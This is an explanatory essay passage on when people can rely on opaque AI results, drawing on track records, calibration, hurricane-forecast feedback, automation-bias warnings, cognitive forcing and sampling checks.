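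The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have done better because they had learned from the first puzzles to look for strange moves, or because the later puzzles were easier. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test would have shown whether the particular concepts mattered.

If the improvement is real, people can learn at least some concepts that a machine found without them, so an unfamiliar concept is not necessarily beyond us permanently. However, the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to teach, and the grandmasters learned from examples rather than an explanation. Schut and colleagues could describe the concepts only roughly, so the grandmasters may be unable to put most of what they learned into words.

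### When a simple model is enough

Sometimes people can avoid the problem by using a model they can read. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that they should do this for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining an opaque model afterwards. She wrote that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data has a modest number of meaningful inputs. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula.

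One of her reasons is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. A simple model may also match a complicated one because the data contain little to find. If the inputs are almost no help in predicting who will be arrested, a more complicated model can't do much better.

Rudin's claim is still a sensible starting point for data in tables, such as loan applications. It doesn't extend to every current use of AI, because nobody has written a short set of rules for holding a conversation or translating a novel. Wolfram, in a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, argues that machine learning would probably lose much of its power if we required its results to be understandable. That may be true of language, but his own experiments included tasks with simple solutions that training had missed.

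A bank can settle this for its own loans without settling it in general. It can build a short scorecard and a neural network from the same past loans, then compare their errors on other loans. If the two do equally well, the bank loses no accuracy by choosing the scorecard, and Lucie can check how it calculated her score.

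## How can people rely well on a result that nobody can explain?

If the bank's neural network does better than the scorecard, the bank needs some reason other than an explanation to believe the network's answers. The simplest reason is that someone can check them. Suppose a program reports that 1,000,000,016,000,000,063 is 1,000,000,007 times 1,000,000,009. Finding those factors by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on would take about a billion divisions, but one long multiplication confirms them. Machine-checked proofs have the same advantage. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that a network's opacity stops mattering when scientists can verify its output independently.

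Some results can be checked, but only slowly. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape a protein folds into, and a laboratory can measure the real shape later. Measuring every protein would make the predictions pointless, so scientists check some of them and trust others based on that track record.

### How much a track record proves

Suppose a machine has answered 300 questions without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1%, it would do this only about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The record is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But it is weak evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, because a machine with an error rate of 0.1% would get all 300 right about 74% of the time. As a rule of thumb, *n* answers without an error suggest, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 3/*n*.

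This calculation assumes that the next questions resemble the earlier ones. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* cites a view that AlphaFold's record holds up because scientists already knew nearly all the basic shapes that single-domain proteins take, so new proteins rarely differ much from the training examples. The paper also notes that AlphaFold can accurately predict the shape of a single haemoglobin chain, although in nature the chain would never take this shape without its iron-containing haem group. The prediction is right about the finished protein but would mislead someone who wanted to know how the chain behaves alone.

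A machine can also state how confident it is, and people can check this against its results. If about 80% of the answers it marked "80% sure" turned out to be right, and other levels matched too, a user can accept the surest answers and check the rest. The stated confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day will match the results but won't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

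### Can reliability justify belief?

In 2018 Durán and Formanek argued that a person is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps. Their evidence of reliability goes beyond a run of correct predictions and includes tests of the program, checks that small changes don't overturn its results, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, which Durán co-wrote, concedes that the account doesn't settle how to combine these kinds of evidence or which cases the reliability covers.

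How far people can rely on a good record depends heavily on the range of cases it covers. The same chapter describes a network that predicts quantities for climate models. It was accurate in tests but failed when the sea surface was more than 4°C warmer than in its training data. A good record in today's climate would not have revealed that failure.

Duede argues that a track record alone can't justify belief in deep learning models (neural networks with many layers). Training can produce many networks that score equally well in tests but behave differently in use. Because the networks are opaque, scientists often can't tell which will fail, or when. In some fields, extreme events are also common enough that a test set will miss many kinds of them.

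Scientists trust an instrument because of its track record and because a physical process connects its reading to what it measures. In a Geiger counter, radiation sets off a cascade of electric charge in a gas. Early astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, but a physical process still connected the image to the planet. A simulation has no such connection, so scientists rely on knowing its equations and why its methods for solving them work. Duede argues that a neural network offers neither kind of support, since it calculates its output from a learned function and nobody knows what principles that function applies.

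Trusting a network isn't like trusting an expert either. A physicist can accept a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it, but only if the mathematician, or someone the mathematician relies on, has examined the proof. Nobody can examine a network's reasons. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in trusting these networks, and concludes that the justification must be of a new kind, perhaps based on experiments on the networks themselves. Durán and Formanek's list allows for such experiments, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

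The contrast with instruments is also less sharp than Duede suggests. A mercury thermometer fails below about −39°C, where mercury freezes, and someone who knew no physics could discover this only by testing it. But temperature is a single number, so people can easily see whether a reading is near the limit. A network may take thousands of inputs, and people can't easily tell whether a new case resembles earlier ones. In practice, safe reliance depends on how soon they notice when a new case is different.

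### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, through 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Its advantage was as much as 30% for forecasts five days ahead. If an official forecast missed by 200 miles, a forecast 30% better would miss by 140.

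Nobody fully understands why the model is so accurate. It predicts a storm's strength using weather data on a grid of 28-kilometre squares, although forecasters thought this required very fine detail. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes the data as 100 times coarser than that of traditional models and says why the model works is an open research question.

Forecasters can rely on a forecast that nobody can explain because they get unusually good feedback. Anyone can measure the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions, and compare it with the errors of other forecasts for the same storm. New forecasts arrive several times a day. Forecasts also don't change the storm's path, so acting on one doesn't hide its errors. A bank gets much worse feedback. If it refuses Lucie a loan because of a neural network's score, it never learns whether she would have repaid.

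Good feedback also shows which predictions deserve trust. DeepMind's model has been clearly better than the NHC at predicting tracks but only about as good at predicting strength. A method that combines several models and corrects their biases has predicted strength best. The European Centre's AI model predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its strength forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past averages. A good record for one AI model is no reason to trust another, as the title of Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) suggests.

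Even this record provides limited evidence, because forecasts for the same storm tend to be right or wrong together, so dozens of them may amount to only a few independent tests. The first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, Isaias, formed in October, so the 30% figure includes no Atlantic hurricane from that season. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model forecast a track towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models initially forecast one towards southeastern Louisiana. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, which made the forecast an impressive success, though for only one storm.

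Rare events are harder to learn from. The model now produces 1,000 possible futures for each storm, so that forecasters can see unlikely but dangerous ones. If ten of them show the storm strengthening suddenly before it reaches land, the implied chance is 1%. To check that figure, forecasters would need hundreds of similar storms, which could take decades to collect. By then the climate may have changed, and the developers will have replaced the model several times. They can test a new version on past storms that weren't in its training data, but those storms come from the old climate.

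People still issue the official forecasts, partly because they can keep them steady. A model's prediction can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, which makes it hard to decide whether to evacuate a town. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid this. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around while the NHC moved its own gradually east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compared the forecasts, thought the NHC had settled on the right track sooner. A program could also steady a forecast by averaging successive runs, so this benefit may not always require a person.

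### Warnings and reliability signals

Most people who use AI never get this kind of feedback, so researchers have looked for substitutes. The simplest is a warning. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify imaginary tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system gave advice on 60 samples. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 split of colours. People then classified more samples without the AI's advice.

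The table shows how often people misclassified that kind of sample. In Experiment 1, the warning said that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two experiments, it said that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

| | With AI: warned | With AI: not warned | Afterwards: warned | Afterwards: not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 people) | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| Experiment 2 (198 people) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
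| Experiment 3 (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

The warning seemed to work well in the first two experiments, but in the third it barely helped while the AI was giving advice. Another group in Experiment 3 never had the AI and misclassified only 4% of these samples in the first part, so even people who had read the warning did far worse with the AI than they probably would have alone.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people from repeating the AI's mistake afterwards, because unwarned people did significantly worse than the group without AI and warned people did not. This is weak support, since the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. A third group in Experiment 1 read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and misclassified 20% of the samples with the AI's help. People who read that 20% of the recommendations were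 wrong misclassified 13%. The difference was not significant, so it isn't clear that mentioning errors works better than mentioning accuracy.

Knowing roughly how often an AI is wrong may not protect people from its mistakes. People in Experiment 1 who got no warning estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they still followed much of its bad advice. Knowing that it failed on one kind of sample would have helped them more.

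In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues had 72 physicians trained in AI work through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians were also meant to see ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation. The light was based on how confident three language models from different companies were in the recommendation. Under the registered plan, it was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

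Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, but the true benefit could be small. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The planted errors may also have made the lights seem more effective than they would be in a clinic. Other models can probably spot an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one that a language model made itself, because they may make the language model's mistake too. The doctors were using three opaque systems to decide when to doubt a fourth answer, which works only to the extent that the systems fail on different cases.

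### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Researchers had already tried delaying an algorithm's advice when *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three "cognitive forcing" designs, a term borrowed from medicine. People had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, ask for it, or wait for it. They overrelied on the AI less with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. Showing arguments for and against an answer is a related way to stop people from settling on the first answer they see.

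*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on similar designs. People judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI system that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for some pairs and only on request for others. They requested it 26.5% of the time and followed it more when they had requested it, but their overall accuracy was about the same either way. In the second, people always saw the AI's answer but sometimes had to ask for a score showing how similar it rated the faces. When they asked for the score, they followed the AI less, probably because they asked when they already doubted its answer.

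In the third experiment, 86 people decided for themselves first on some pairs, and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance, but also makes people reject more correct advice. The results of the third experiment look different if we count every pair, including those for which the AI's answer never appeared.

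| Share of all pairs | AI's answer shown immediately | Own decision first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person gives the other answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| AI wrong, person gives the same answer | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Person's final answer right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

People who decided first rejected fewer of the AI's right answers but shared slightly more of its wrong ones. Only 0.9 points of the 2.8% came from people who abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which the researchers count as overreliance. In the other 1.9 points, the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, so nothing prompted them to reconsider. Showing advice only when the person and the AI disagree can't correct mistakes they share. Each condition included only three wrong AI answers per person, so these small differences are uncertain, and the difference in overall accuracy was not significant.

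A machine can also mark when a decision needs careful thought without giving the answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 who held master titles. In some games, an AI system showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only marked those moments as important, and in the rest it gave no help.

Both kinds of help were better than none. Revealing the move helped more at that moment, but players then took longer over their next moves and made more mistakes. The alert helped less at first but led to better play afterwards. Alerts gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of revealed moves, while weaker players often needed to see the move.

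Poulidis and colleagues think that revealed moves interrupted the players' thinking and reduced their effort. The moves may also have led the players into positions they didn't understand, as AlphaZero's odd bishop moves might. If so, the lack of an explanation caused some of the harm. An unexplained answer is easier to use when it finishes the task, as a factorisation does, than when a person has to carry on from it.

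### Does a human check still add anything?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in tasks where people had to choose an answer, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something. Vicente and Matute note that giving people explanations made no significant difference to how well the combination did.

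Later results are mixed. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of doctors, one with access to GPT-4 and one with only the usual references. Access to the model did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial found a modest improvement, and that training doctors to use AI may increase the benefit.

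The face-matching experiment shows how small the difference can be between overrides that help and overrides that hurt. If an AI is right 92.5% of the time, overriding it improves accuracy only when people override its wrong answers at more than 12.3 times the rate of its right ones. People who decided first overrode the AI in 62% of the cases where it was wrong and 4.3% of those where it was right, a ratio of about 14. They were 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. People who saw its answer immediately had a ratio of about 12 and were 0.2 points less accurate than the AI alone.

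If the machine were right 99% of the time and the people who decided first disagreed with it at the same rates, they would be right only about 95% of the time, almost four points less often than the machine alone. The real loss might be smaller, because earlier studies that Kokje and colleagues cite found that people rely more on a more accurate system, even if nobody tells them how accurate it is. But they would have to be much more selective about overruling the machine just to avoid lowering accuracy.

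A person can still add something by using evidence the machine didn't have. A doctor can ask the patient another question, and the Royal Majesty's officers could have checked their second navigation system. Looking again at the same photographs or table of facts the machine used is less likely to help, unless the person tends to make different mistakes from the machine.

People can also check a random sample of a machine's answers to see whether it is still as accurate as it was, instead of judging every answer again. Suppose a machine has been wrong 1% of the time, and someone checks 300 randomly chosen recent answers by a slower method they trust. They should find about three errors. If they find nine, the error rate has very probably risen, because at a 1% error rate fewer than one in 200 such samples would contain at least that many errors. Sampling does little to catch errors in the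 answers nobody checked, but it shows people when to stop relying on the machine. To do the same with loans, a bank would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom its network would refuse, and see how many repay.
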